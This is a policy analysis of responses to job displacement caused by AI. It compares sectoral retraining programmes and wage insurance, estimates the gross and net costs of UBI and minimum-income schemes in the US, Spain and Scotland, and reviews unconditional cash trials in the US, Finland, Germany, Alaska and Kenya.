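Sectoral employment programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, then teach them the skills for one occupation, often leading to a certificate that many employers recognise. They also have students practise interviews and teamwork, help with problems such as childcare and transport, and keep in touch with employers. *Do sectoral employment programs work?* (Gasper, Henderson and Berman, 2017) studied three large programmes in New York City and found that participants who received industry-specific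 training gained more than those who did not.

Participants in the trials that Katz and colleagues reviewed earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations, not because more of them had jobs. Sectoral employment programmes therefore come closest to achieving the aim of retraining. J-PAL's *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022) summarises the review for policymakers.

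A cleaner who becomes an IT technician can raise her pay by a third because cleaning pays so little, but a laid-off accountant who retrains for the same job would earn less than before because accounting pays well. The training providers also screened applicants, and in WorkAdvance, one of the best-known trials, they took only about one in five. The trials compared people who had all passed the screening, so the gains are real, but they would probably be smaller if the programmes had to take everybody.

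Of these programmes, Year Up is the most relevant to young people whom no firm has hired. It takes low-income people aged 18 to 24, teaches them for six months and then places them in a company for a six-month internship. In a randomised trial it raised earnings by roughly $7,000 a year. It cost about $28,000 per student, and the companies paid more than half. If AI leads companies to hire fewer beginners, they may also want fewer interns, and Year Up would lose internship places and funding.

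### Austria and Sweden

When Austria's state-owned steel industry cut thousands of jobs in the late 1980s, the company in Linz set up a foundation for the people it laid off. Members began with several weeks of career guidance and could then study for years, in some cases for a full apprenticeship or a degree. The company, the unemployment service and the remaining steelworkers shared the cost. Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found that members had higher wages and better employment records than other laid-off steelworkers for at least five years after leaving the foundation. This comparison may overstate the foundation's effect, because workers chose whether to join and the more ambitious ones may have been more likely to do so. The result is still among the few good ones for experienced workers who had lost decent jobs.

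In Sweden, unions and employers' associations have run job security councils since the 1970s. Employers fund them with a levy, about 0.3% of payroll for white-collar staff, and a laid-off worker can see an adviser as soon as the employer gives notice, often months before the job ends. A 2015 OECD review reported that about 85% of displaced Swedish workers found a new job within a year, one of the highest rates among rich countries. But Sweden has also had strong demand for skilled workers, so the figure does not show how much the councils contributed.

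Since 2022 Sweden has also paid mid-career workers to study for up to 44 weeks, replacing as much as 80% of their wages up to a cap. Applicants must have worked for several years, but they don't need to have lost their job. A freelance translator whose rates are falling could retrain while she still has work. American programs usually require a layoff first, which a freelancer may never have.

### Have past programmes failed?

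Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that past programmes barely helped the workers they were meant for and made economic change more expensive for everyone. They believe that society gains most from new technology when workers and capital move quickly out of old jobs and into new ones, and that bigger safety nets would slow this and leave millions of people idle.

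The evidence supports Gramm and Solon on large, general training programmes. Gains under the Job Training Partnership Act were small, access to training money under the Workforce Investment Act produced no measurable gains, and Mathematica's evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was unfavourable. TAA also required younger workers to enrol in training to keep their benefits, which is close to what Gramm and Solon mean by idling people.

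Their argument fails for wage insurance, which pays only people who have gone back to work. It shortened their time unemployed and saved the government money. Austria's foundation and the sectoral programmes are also hard to call failures, and Hyman's estimate for TAA training is favourable over ten years.

Few of the factory workers displaced by Chinese imports got help from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and as a group they did not move smoothly into better jobs. TAA cannot have held back the workers it did not reach. The program cost less than $1 billion a year, which is little by federal standards.

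### When AI changes the job during the course

In the 2010s, politicians often advised people who had lost factory or office jobs to learn to code. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, according to an earlier version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study. Sectoral programmes also risk training people for jobs that then become scarcer. Per Scholas, which had some of the strongest results in WorkAdvance, trains people for entry-level IT support, and AI systems now answer routine support questions well.

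How much this matters depends on how long the course takes to pay off. A year in class instead of a $40,000 job, plus $5,000 in fees, costs a worker $45,000. If the new occupation pays $8,000 a year more, the worker needs between five and six years to earn that back.

If there is some chance each year that AI permanently eliminates the pay advantage, the expected gain over a long career, ignoring interest, is the yearly advantage divided by the yearly risk. With a risk of one in ten, the expected gain is $80,000 and the course is worth taking. With a risk of one in five, it is $40,000 and the student would lose money on average. A 55-year-old who plans to work for ten more years can expect to gain only about $52,000 even at the lower risk, so older workers have the smallest margin over the cost of the course.

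A 12-week course with the same fees costs about $14,000 in total. Even if it raises pay by only $4,000 a year, the student recovers that in about three and a half years. This favours short courses that workers can repeat as jobs change, preferably with an employer ready to hire them. Workers could also train for jobs that AI is slow to take over, such as nursing or electrical work, but those courses are often long, and many displaced office workers may not want the jobs.

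Hyman and colleagues point out that people who retrain need savings to live on and must foresee which industries will grow, and where. Wage insurance doesn't depend on a forecast, because it supplements pay in whichever job the person finds. Dynan and colleagues think that policies that work in several different AI futures would be especially valuable. Wage insurance meets that standard better than long courses do, as long as there are jobs to take.

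Scale may be a bigger problem than the choice of course. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, the research group GovAI asks whether the training pilots and grants in current bills could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive quickly. Private funding is also too small. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the Democrat Gina Raimondo and the Republican Eric Holcomb founded a nonprofit, RAISE US, with more than $500 million. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and plans to connect schools more closely with employers, much as the sectoral programmes do. At Year Up's cost per student, $500 million would train about 18,000 people, while some 6 million Americans work in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and have little to fall back on.

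## What would a guaranteed minimum income or a universal basic income cost?

Unlike wage insurance and retraining, a cash floor does not require that jobs be available. It would reach graduates whom no firm has hired and freelancers whose rates have collapsed, and payments would continue if the jobs never came back. The usual objection is its cost, and estimates for the United States differ by a factor of more than six.

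A guaranteed minimum income shrinks as a household's other income rises, while a universal basic income (UBI) pays everyone the same amount. Each household ends up with the same money under either policy if the government taxes the UBI back at the rate at which it would withdraw the minimum income. The UBI still sounds more expensive, and much of the disagreement over cost is about whether to count payments that the government recovers through taxes.

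### How the two payments match

A minimum income needs a floor, G, which is the payment to someone with no earnings, and a withdrawal rate, t, which is the share of each extra dollar earned that the government takes off the payment. Someone who earns Y receives:

*payment = G − tY*

The payment reaches zero at the break-even point, where earnings equal G/t, the income floor divided by the withdrawal rate. With a floor of $15,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, a person earning $10,000 receives a payment of $10,000, for a total income of $20,000. The break-even point is $30,000.

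Now suppose the government pays everyone $15,000 instead, and taxes the first $30,000 of earnings at 50%.

| Earnings | Minimum income payment | Final income | UBI | Tax | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
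| $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The gross cost of a programme is all the money it pays out. For these five people, it is $30,000 with the minimum income and $75,000 with the UBI. The net cost is the gross cost minus the tax recipients pay back and the spending on any programmes the payment replaces. The UBI's recipients pay back $45,000 in tax, so its net cost is also $30,000.

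Nobody in the table pays for the $30,000 net cost, so the money still has to come from someone else. If the 50% tax applied to all earnings, the person earning $60,000 would pay $30,000 in tax and get $15,000 back, which would cover half of the net cost.

The economist Milton Friedman proposed a scheme of this kind in 1962, calling it a negative income tax. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, note that it is equivalent in accounting terms to a UBI with a flat tax. They suggest that keeping the payment and the tax separate may have a political advantage, because high earners could feel they were getting something and claiming the money would carry no stigma.

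The two do differ in how they are administered. A UBI is paid to everyone, and the tax office adjusts for income afterward. With a guaranteed minimum income, people generally have to apply, and an agency has to determine their earnings before it pays them.

### From $5 trillion to under $1 trillion

Paying $15,000 a year to every American would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. The payment would still be slightly below the poverty line for a person living alone and less than two-thirds of the average Social Security pension.

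The low estimates are of net cost. Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, estimate that a roughly poverty-level UBI in Britain would have a net cost of about £45 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. A similar method applied to American household incomes in 2024, with $16,000 for each adult and $8,000 for each child, gives a net cost of $784 billion, or 2.7% of GDP, and a gross cost of $4.86 trillion. A rougher version that uses average household sizes gives a net cost of about 2% of GDP.

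| Step from gross to net cost | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Payments to everyone | 4,860 |
| Minus payments to households above their break-even point, which pay it all back | −3,050 |
| Minus tax from households below their break-even point | −1,030 |
| Net cost | 780 |

About 130 million people would be better off financially. A single person would break even at an income of $32,000 and a couple with two children at $96,000. In theory, the official poverty rate would fall from 10.6% to roughly zero.

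The net cost is the amount that moves from some people to others, so it is the better guide to how much poorer the people paying would be. The gross cost is the amount that has to pass through the Treasury. If Congress passed the payment but not the tax to fund it, the government would bear the full gross cost.

The $784 billion figure assumes a new 50% tax from the first dollar of income, on top of existing taxes. With payroll and income tax included, a couple with two children would at first lose about 58 cents of each extra dollar they earned, and nearly 70 cents as their income approached $96,000. A raise from $35,000 to $50,000 would leave them about $5,000 better off. The estimate also assumes that nobody would work less as a result, which trials of cash payments can partly test.

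The charge would apply to other benefits as well as wages. A pensioner with $20,000 from Social Security would receive another $16,000, pay a $10,000 charge and end up with $26,000. Exempting pensions would leave pensioners better off, but it would raise the net cost.

A lower withdrawal rate would also raise the cost. If the rate in the first table were a third instead of a half, the break-even point would move from $30,000 to $45,000, and a person earning $30,000 would gain $5,000 instead of nothing. A program cannot combine a high floor, a low withdrawal rate and a low cost.

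This calculation includes no funding for the $784 billion, because the 50% charge stops at the break-even point. Congress would also have to raise that sum from people who gain nothing.

A payment of $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child would have a net cost of $1.93 trillion, or 6.6% of GDP. That payment is 50% larger than the previous one, but its net cost is nearly two and a half times as high because many more households fall below the break-even point.

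A poverty-line UBI costs less relative to GDP as a country gets richer, because the poverty line rises only with prices, while GDP has grown much faster. In 1967, its net cost would have been more than 9% of GDP. But the net cost rises when people lose work. In 2024 dollars, it would have been about $809 billion in 2005 and $946 billion in 2010, after the Great Recession.

This matters for AI because 2024 incomes come from an economy in which most people have jobs. If ten million single people each lost a job paying $40,000 and found no other work, the net cost would rise by $160 billion, while the gross cost would not change. In the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI makes GDP about 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be, but all the gain goes to owners of capital. There would be more income to tax, but the added income would not be wages.

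### Who would lose if a UBI replaced other benefits?

Some supporters want to pay for a UBI by abolishing existing programmes. Charles Murray, a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, has argued that the swap could be roughly cost-neutral. Hoynes and Rothstein could not reproduce that result. They note that Murray would also abolish programmes such as student loans and farm price supports, and that his payment is smaller and partly phases out.

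Hoynes and Rothstein give the example of a universal basic income of $12,000 a year for each adult, which would have cost about $3 trillion in 2017, or three-quarters of all federal spending. About half of current spending on transfers goes to Medicare and Medicaid, which provide public health insurance mainly for older people and poor people respectively, and nearly a third goes to Social Security pensions. If those three programs were kept, abolishing all the other transfers on Hoynes and Rothstein's list, including food aid, tax credits and disability benefits, would cover only about a fifth of the cost.

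Replacing all existing benefits with a flat payment would shift money mainly from old and disabled people to healthy working-age adults without children. Hoynes and Rothstein found that cash benefits, tax credits and food aid, adjusted for household size, averaged $12,600 a person in households with elderly members, $8,000 in households with a disabled member, $2,200 in other families with children and $500 in the rest. They calculate that the average senior would lose more than a third of their benefits, counting health insurance.

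Poor parents could lose too. In 2017 a single mother with two children who earned $15,000 could get about $5,500 from the earned income tax credit and $1,800 from the child tax credit. Replacing both with $12,000 would leave her $4,700 better off, but losing food aid could cancel most of that gain. A childless worker with the same earnings, who got almost nothing before, would gain almost the full $12,000.

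Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, conclude that a UBI would be extremely expensive and do very little to reduce inequality. The claim about expense depends on whether one looks at the gross or the net cost. The claim about inequality is true of a UBI that replaces existing benefits, but much less true of one that is added to them and funded by high earners. These two designs have close to opposite effects on the poor, and Hoynes and Rothstein describe the second as a potentially very large transfer to people on low incomes.

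Childless young adults get the least from the present American system, and they include many of the people who can't find a first job in occupations exposed to AI. Shifting benefits toward them looks unfair to pensioners and poor parents, but it would help one of the groups that AI seems to be hurting now. A minimum income on top of existing benefits would help these young adults without taking anything from pensioners or poor parents.

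### Spain's minimum income

Spain has had a national minimum income scheme, the *Ingreso Mínimo Vital*, since 2020. In 2026 it guarantees a single adult about €730 a month, and the largest families can get up to €1,613, El Cronista reports. In June it reached 860,458 households with more than 2.6 million people, according to the Ministry of Inclusion's *El Ingreso Mínimo Vital llega en junio a más de 2.6 millones* (2026).

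The average payment is well below the maximum because the scheme only tops up what people already have. In April, the average was €540.60 per household, and the scheme cost €497 million (El Cronista, 2026). At that rate, it costs about €6 billion a year, or roughly 0.35% of Spain's GDP.

The scheme is cheap partly because most eligible households do not receive it. Spain's fiscal watchdog, AIReF, estimated that 56% of them did not claim in 2023, according to Crónica Económica. La Voz de Ibiza reports that the 2024 figure was 67% in the Balearic Islands, twelve points above the national average, which implies a national figure of about 55%. If every eligible household had claimed, and those that did not were due as much as the others, the scheme would have cost more than twice as much. The number of households receiving it has grown by nearly 18% in the past year, so take-up may have improved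 since.

AIReF blames complicated procedures and poor coordination between public bodies. It wants the government to award the money automatically and judge need using up-to-date information. Using up-to-date information would matter a great deal to displaced workers, because a test based on last year's income can turn away someone who was well paid until she was laid off in January.

Low take-up and restrictive rules both keep poor households out of the scheme. AIReF calculates that it reaches 21.3% of households at risk of poverty and would reach only 54.6% if every eligible household claimed, according to El Cronista. The ministry replied that the scheme had helped cut poverty to 19.7% of the population in 2024, the lowest in a decade. Employment in Spain also grew strongly in those years, so the fall in poverty can't all be due to the scheme.

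The rules are hard on young people. Applicants who live alone must generally be at least 23, and those under 30 normally have to show that they have lived independently for two years. A graduate who has moved back in with her parents would usually have to apply as part of their household, and would get nothing if her parents earn a decent living. A UBI would pay her directly. The two payments are arithmetically equivalent only when a minimum income reaches everyone it is meant for and assesses people individually.

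### Scotland's plan

In June 2025 the Minimum Income Guarantee Expert Group, which the Scottish Government set up in 2021, published a plan for a higher income floor, citing automation and AI among its reasons. The group wants everyone to have an income at least equal to the relative poverty line by 2036. It puts that line at £11,500 a year for a single adult, £20,000 for a couple and £28,000 for a single parent with two children. Help with housing costs would be extra.

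The payment would shrink from the first £1 of household earnings. If it shrank at the 55% rate of Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, a single adult would receive nothing once they earned about £21,000. Each adult would get their own payment, with more going to the lower earner or the main carer, so that a partner could not control all of the household's money.

Introducing the scheme now would cost an extra £5.9 billion a year, nearly doubling the £6.9 billion the Scottish Government expects to spend on all of its existing benefits in 2025–26. The group hopes that better wages, cheaper services and a stronger British benefit system will bring the cost down before 2036. The first steps, such as ending the five-week wait for Universal Credit and doubling a payment for poor children, would cost £671 million a year, or £496 million if the British government paid for some of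 them.

The plan looks unlikely to go ahead. In its response to the group, the *Minimum Income Guarantee report*, the Scottish Government rules out raising taxes to pay for any part of the plan and notes that the British government controls Universal Credit. The response came out before the May 2026 Scottish election and leaves the later stages to future governments.

People who can work would get the new payment for only 12 months in every 60, then move to Universal Credit. Carers and disabled people would face no limit, and parents would get at least another year. A time limit makes sense if most people find work within a year. If AI leaves too few jobs, people would lose the payment as it became clear that they still needed it.

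### Would a flat payment help a professional with a mortgage?

The office worker in the unemployment insurance example, who earned $85,000, would get $288 a week from a floor of $15,000 a year. That is slightly more than Florida's maximum unemployment benefit and about a third of what Massachusetts would pay. The table shows the totals if the worker lives alone, unemployment is low and Congress adds no extra weeks of unemployment benefits.

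| Time without work | Florida unemployment insurance | Massachusetts unemployment insurance | Flat payment of $15,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3,300 | $21,200 | $7,500 |
| 1 year | $3,300 | $21,200 | $15,000 |
| 2 years | $3,300 | $21,200 | $30,000 |

Decent unemployment insurance is much better for a short spell without work, but the flat payment overtakes Massachusetts's benefits after about 17 months.

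Neither would let the worker keep the house for long. If the mortgage costs $2,000 a month, a payment of $1,250 leaves the worker $750 short before buying any food. Raising the floor to $24,000 would just cover the mortgage, but the higher floor would apply to everyone, at a net cost close to $2 trillion. For the hotel cleaner who earned $26,000 a year, however, $15,000 replaces 58% of her old pay, more than unemployment insurance does in either state. Flat payments are designed to prevent poverty, and they do little to help people keep up with loans they took out when they earned more.

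The table also assumes that the government adjusts payments to income every month. If it did so once a year, as with income tax, a worker laid off at the end of June would already have earned $42,500, which is over the break-even point, and would have to pay back the full $15,000. Britain's Universal Credit avoids this by checking pay monthly, using reports that employers file each time they pay their staff. American states' quarterly wage records would be too slow for that.

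If the laid-off office worker has a working partner, the payment also depends on how the government assesses couples. Suppose the partner earns $50,000, and the floor is $15,000 each with a 50% withdrawal rate. If the government assesses the couple together, they get $5,000 a year, which is their combined $30,000 floor minus half of the partner's earnings. If it assesses them separately, the laid-off worker gets the full $15,000. Separate assessment gives more help to a household that has just lost its main salary, but it would also pay $15,000 to the non-working spouse of a millionaire.

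A government can send flat payments quickly in an emergency. In spring 2020, the US Treasury began sending up to $1,200 to most adults within three weeks of Congress approving the money. But few recipients of flat payments need them. Sending $1,250 a month to every American for six months would cost about $2.6 trillion. If the purpose were to help ten million displaced workers, that would be about $255,000 per displaced worker, although the government could tax some of the money back later.

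Dynan and colleagues recommend no single policy, but they consider UBI only in their fourth scenario, in which AI removes jobs permanently. Where displaced workers can eventually find new jobs, they consider unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. That division fits the cost estimates. Earnings-related benefits for the first year or so would help displaced workers keep up with their mortgages, and a flat floor would support anyone who has no claim, such as a new graduate, or has used it up. Marinescu's proposal, which combines a small Digital Dividend with insurance, is a version of this, although her dividend would start far below any floor.

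### What Musk and Altman have proposed

Elon Musk predicts a much larger payment than a basic income. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would bring "universal high income" rather than universal basic income, and he has used the phrase often since. He argues that AI and robots will make goods and services so plentiful that everybody can have a high standard of living without working. He has not specified an amount, a starting date or a tax to fund it.

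If a universal high income paid each of America's 267 million adults $60,000 a year, its gross cost would be $16 trillion, or about 55% of GDP in 2024. If the economy were three times as large, the same payment would take 18% of GDP, which is less than many European countries already spend on social protection. A universal high income could therefore be affordable, but that depends almost entirely on the economy growing that much. None of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios comes close to such growth, though they leave out a full replacement of human labour.

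Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part of the proceeds.

Altman started from about $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15% for the tax's effect on prices. A 2.5% levy on the remaining $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults. On his figures, more than 60% of that would arrive as shares, which a laid-off worker would have to sell to pay the rent, quite possibly at the same time as millions of others. The amount would also rise and fall with stock and land prices, whereas a basic income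 is supposed to be predictable.

In 2024 Altman suggested another idea, "universal basic compute". Each person would own a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, and could use it, sell it or give it away. He gave no figure for the share. Its value would depend on the market price of computing, so a household that knew how much AI it could run still wouldn't know how much of its mortgage the share would cover.

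Altman's fund could start small and grow with the companies it taxes. Musk's proposal has no similar way to start small before the economy has tripled in size, when many people might already have lost their jobs.

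## What have trials of unconditional cash shown?

In the best trials of unconditional cash, recipients worked about as much as similar people who got no payment, or slightly less. But nearly all the trials were small, temporary or limited to people on low incomes, and the only one aimed at people displaced by AI has about 50 participants.

### Texas and Illinois

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran one of the largest and most careful American trials with two local charities in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman helped fund the trial. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The researchers assigned people at random, so the extra money is the most likely cause of any later difference between the groups.

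Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household incomes were no more than three times the poverty line. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the payments raised it by roughly 40%. About 58% of participants had a job at the start.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised September 2025) that recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked one to two hours a week less. Not counting the payments, their incomes were about $1,800 a year (around 5%) lower. Their partners also worked less, by a similar amount. For each dollar the programme paid out, the household's other income was about 29 cents lower. Incomes rose in both groups over the three years, so recipients typically earned more than at the start, but less than they would have without the payments.

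Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay, hours, security and working conditions, and found no improvement, although supporters of basic income had hoped that the money would let people hold out for better jobs. They could rule out average wage gains of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more likely to look for work, but seem to have sent slightly fewer applications. Their average spell without a job lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8, and they used most of the extra time for leisure. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but were not significantly more likely to start one. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the evidence is weak.

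In surveys, recipients reported spending about $306 a month more than the comparison group. Everyday goods and services accounted for $133 of that, and the rest went to housing, durable goods, health, education, children and gifts. The true increase was probably larger, because surveys tend to miss some spending and recipients saved almost nothing. Recipients ended the trial with an estimated $1,000 more debt than the comparison group, though that figure is very uncertain.

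Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year but not in the second. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and food security also improved a lot at first, then slipped back. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

Payroll records from the months after the payments stopped still show recipients working less, but the gap is smaller and no longer statistically significant. *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”* sets out how Bartik, Broockman and colleagues will measure the longer-run effects, using surveys that continued until early 2026.

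### Why the smaller American pilots disagree

Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 assigned payments at random and published results for employment. In those 30, employment was on average 0.8 percentage points higher among recipients, but the results ranged from 18.9 points lower to 20 points higher.

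Chance could explain much of that range. The typical pilot had about 150 recipients and 175 people in the comparison group. If half of each group would normally have a job, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points. A true 4-point fall in employment could therefore appear as anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 7. On average, 37% of participants also dropped out of the research, and those who stayed may have been doing better or worse than those who left.

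In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment was 3.2 percentage points lower on average. These four are a better guide than the 26 smaller ones, but a large trial can still be unreliable. The largest, in Los Angeles, paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year and lost 55% of its sample. OpenResearch kept 96% of its participants answering surveys until the end and could check many answers against payroll records.

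Campaigners for cash payments interpret the American pilots differently. The Economic Security Project's *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income?* (2026) covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes that measured it. However, some of the review's evidence comes from weaker study designs and participants' own accounts. A rise among recipients alone does not show that cash helped, because employment rose nationwide as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

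### Finland and Germany

Finland's trial paid 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, according to *Basic income experiment* (2020) by Kela, the Finnish benefits agency. For most of them, the payment replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, so they received no extra money while out of work. Recipients did not have to look for a job, and they kept the payment if they found one. The comparison group stayed on ordinary benefits.

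Finland's basic income trial made work pay much better, according to *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021). The share of a full-time wage that a person lost to tax and reduced benefits fell by 23 percentage points. Yet recipients hardly changed how much they worked. Verho and colleagues estimate that the effect in the first year was between 2.3 fewer days of work and 5.4 more. Recipients worked somewhat more than the comparison group in the second year, but the government had tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits at the start of 2018, so the basic income may not have caused the difference.

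Finnish recipients reported better mental wellbeing and felt more financially secure. But fewer than a third of them answered the survey, and an even smaller share of the comparison group did, so these findings are less certain than the employment figures.

Germany's recent pilot gave extra money to people who already had jobs. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen used mostly small donations to pay 122 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. The recipients were 21 to 40 years old and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, according to the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, one of the institutions involved. The payment raised their incomes by 46% to 109%. A comparison group of 1,580 people received nothing (Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, *The real effects of basic income*).

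In *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found that recipients did not leave work or significantly cut their hours. Their mental health and life satisfaction improved. They gave just under 8% of the money to charity or to family and friends.

The German trial's results rest on data from only 107 recipients, according to WU Vienna (2025). A sample that small could easily miss a fall in employment as large as the one in Texas and Illinois. The trial is good evidence that people do not give up work in large numbers when given three years of basic income, but it cannot rule out a modest effect.

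### Alaska and Kenya

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, using income from a fund built on the state's oil revenue. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck 2023) puts the payment at about $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for an average household. Everyone in the state is eligible, so researchers cannot compare recipients with other Alaskans. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu 2022) instead compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before the dividend began.

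Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think the money led some people to work less, while residents' extra spending created jobs for others. This explanation fits their finding that employment did better in businesses that sell locally, such as shops and restaurants, than in industries that sell outside the state. Feinberg and Kuehn, using a different method, found that Alaskans worked less because of the dividend.

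The dividend also seems to have affected health and crime. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that substance-abuse incidents rose by 10% in the four weeks after each payment, while property crime fell by 8%.

The longest trial in a poorer country is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised 12 years of payments to every adult in 44 villages. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* puts the payment at about $0.75 a day, enough for the most basic needs. Another 80 villages got payments for two years, others got a single lump sum, and 100 villages got nothing.

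After about two years, villages promised 12 years of unconditional cash had more businesses and higher revenues than villages without payments. People there worked as much as before, but some had moved from paid jobs into self-employment (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), *Universal Basic Income*). Early in the pandemic, recipients were somewhat less likely to go hungry, fall ill or be depressed.

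### Comparing the effects on employment

| Trial | Who received it | Payment | Duration | Comparison group | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, US | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | Employment 3.9 points lower |
| 30 randomised US pilots, including OpenResearch | Mostly low-income parents | About $600 a month on average | 19 months on average | Varies | 0.8 points higher on average; 3.2 points lower in the four largest |
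| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month, replacing benefits | 2 years | People on ordinary benefits | Between 2.3 fewer and 5.4 more days of work in year one |
| Germany | 122 workers aged 21–40 | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 1,580 people with no payment | No significant change in hours |
| Alaska | Nearly all residents | About $2,000 a year | Since 1982 | Mix of other states | No change in employment; part-time work 1.8 points higher |
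| Kenya | Adults in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day | 12 years | 100 villages with no payment | No overall change; more self-employment |

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. Alaska's dividend is worth about a third as much per household as the OpenResearch payments. If the effect on work shrank in proportion, employment in Alaska would fall by 1.3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be missed in a comparison between states. In Finland, most recipients were no richer than before unless they took a job, so they had little reason to work less.

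The estimated effect of cash on employment also depends on how researchers measure work. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' employment was 2.2 percentage points lower according to surveys but 6.6 points lower in the payroll records that employers file with the state. The headline figure of 3.9 points combines the two. Payroll records miss freelance and gig work, but recipients did not report doing more of it. Trials that rely only on surveys may therefore understate how much recipients cut back on work.

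The difference between Germany and the United States is the hardest to explain. The German payments were larger relative to income, yet recipients did not noticeably work less. Perhaps they had better jobs and more to lose by leaving. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann et al., 2025) shows that economic theory cannot predict the effect on employment, because cash could lead people to spend more time out of work or to find jobs that suit them better and stay longer. The German recipients were more satisfied at work, but the trial may also have been too small to detect a fall in employment.

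### What small, temporary trials cannot show

The 1,000 recipients in OpenResearch's trial lived among millions of other people in 19 counties around Dallas and Chicago, so their extra spending could not raise rents there. If every household got the money, landlords in places with too few homes would probably charge more and end up with some of the payment.

Wages could also change. If several million people left their worst-paid jobs, employers would have to raise pay or make the work more pleasant, though some might automate the jobs instead. Employers in a trial do not know which applicants receive the money and have no reason to change anything.

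The Kenyan trial captures more of these effects because it pays whole villages. In a separate study of one-off GiveDirectly payments in Kenya, Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues found large gains for local businesses and a rise in prices of only about 0.1%. But rural Kenya may have had workers and shops with spare capacity, so this result is weak evidence about the housing market in Chicago.

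Trials also leave out the tax that would fund a national scheme. Donors or outside grants paid for most of them, and OpenResearch's recipients kept the full payment however much they earned. Under the national scheme described in the previous section, with a net cost of $784 billion, people would lose another 50 cents of each dollar they earned up to the break-even point, which would give them a reason to work less beyond the payment itself.

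Even without that second reason, the lower earnings would raise the cost. If recipients' other income fell by 29 cents for each dollar they gained, as in the OpenResearch trial, they would earn about $227 billion less. The 50% charge would bring in about $114 billion less, raising the net cost by nearly 15%.

People who expect payments for life may behave differently from people who know the money will stop. The trial paid $12,000 a year for three years, or $36,000 in total. If the same payments were for life, a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 could expect $600,000. Quitting a career would be reckless with the trial's payments but might not be with lifelong ones.

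A lasting payment could make people more enterprising. In Kenya, villages with two-year payments had noticeably smaller economic gains than villages with 12-year payments, although both had received the same amount of money when researchers compared them. Lump sums did about as well as the 12-year promise, or better. People seem to invest more when they have a large sum in hand or can count on a lasting income.

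The OpenResearch data are some evidence that short trials are still useful. Recipients spent nearly all of the money as it arrived, whereas under the standard economic model a typical recipient would have spent only about 10% of it during the three years and saved the rest. If people respond mainly to the monthly amount, a lifelong payment might affect work about as much as the three-year one did, but no trial in a rich country has lasted long enough to test this.

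### Kearney and Mogstad's doubts

Kearney and Mogstad argued in 2019 that a UBI would be expensive, would do little to reduce inequality or help people get ahead, and could be harmful. They would rather subsidise the wages of low-paid workers and give targeted help to people in the greatest need.

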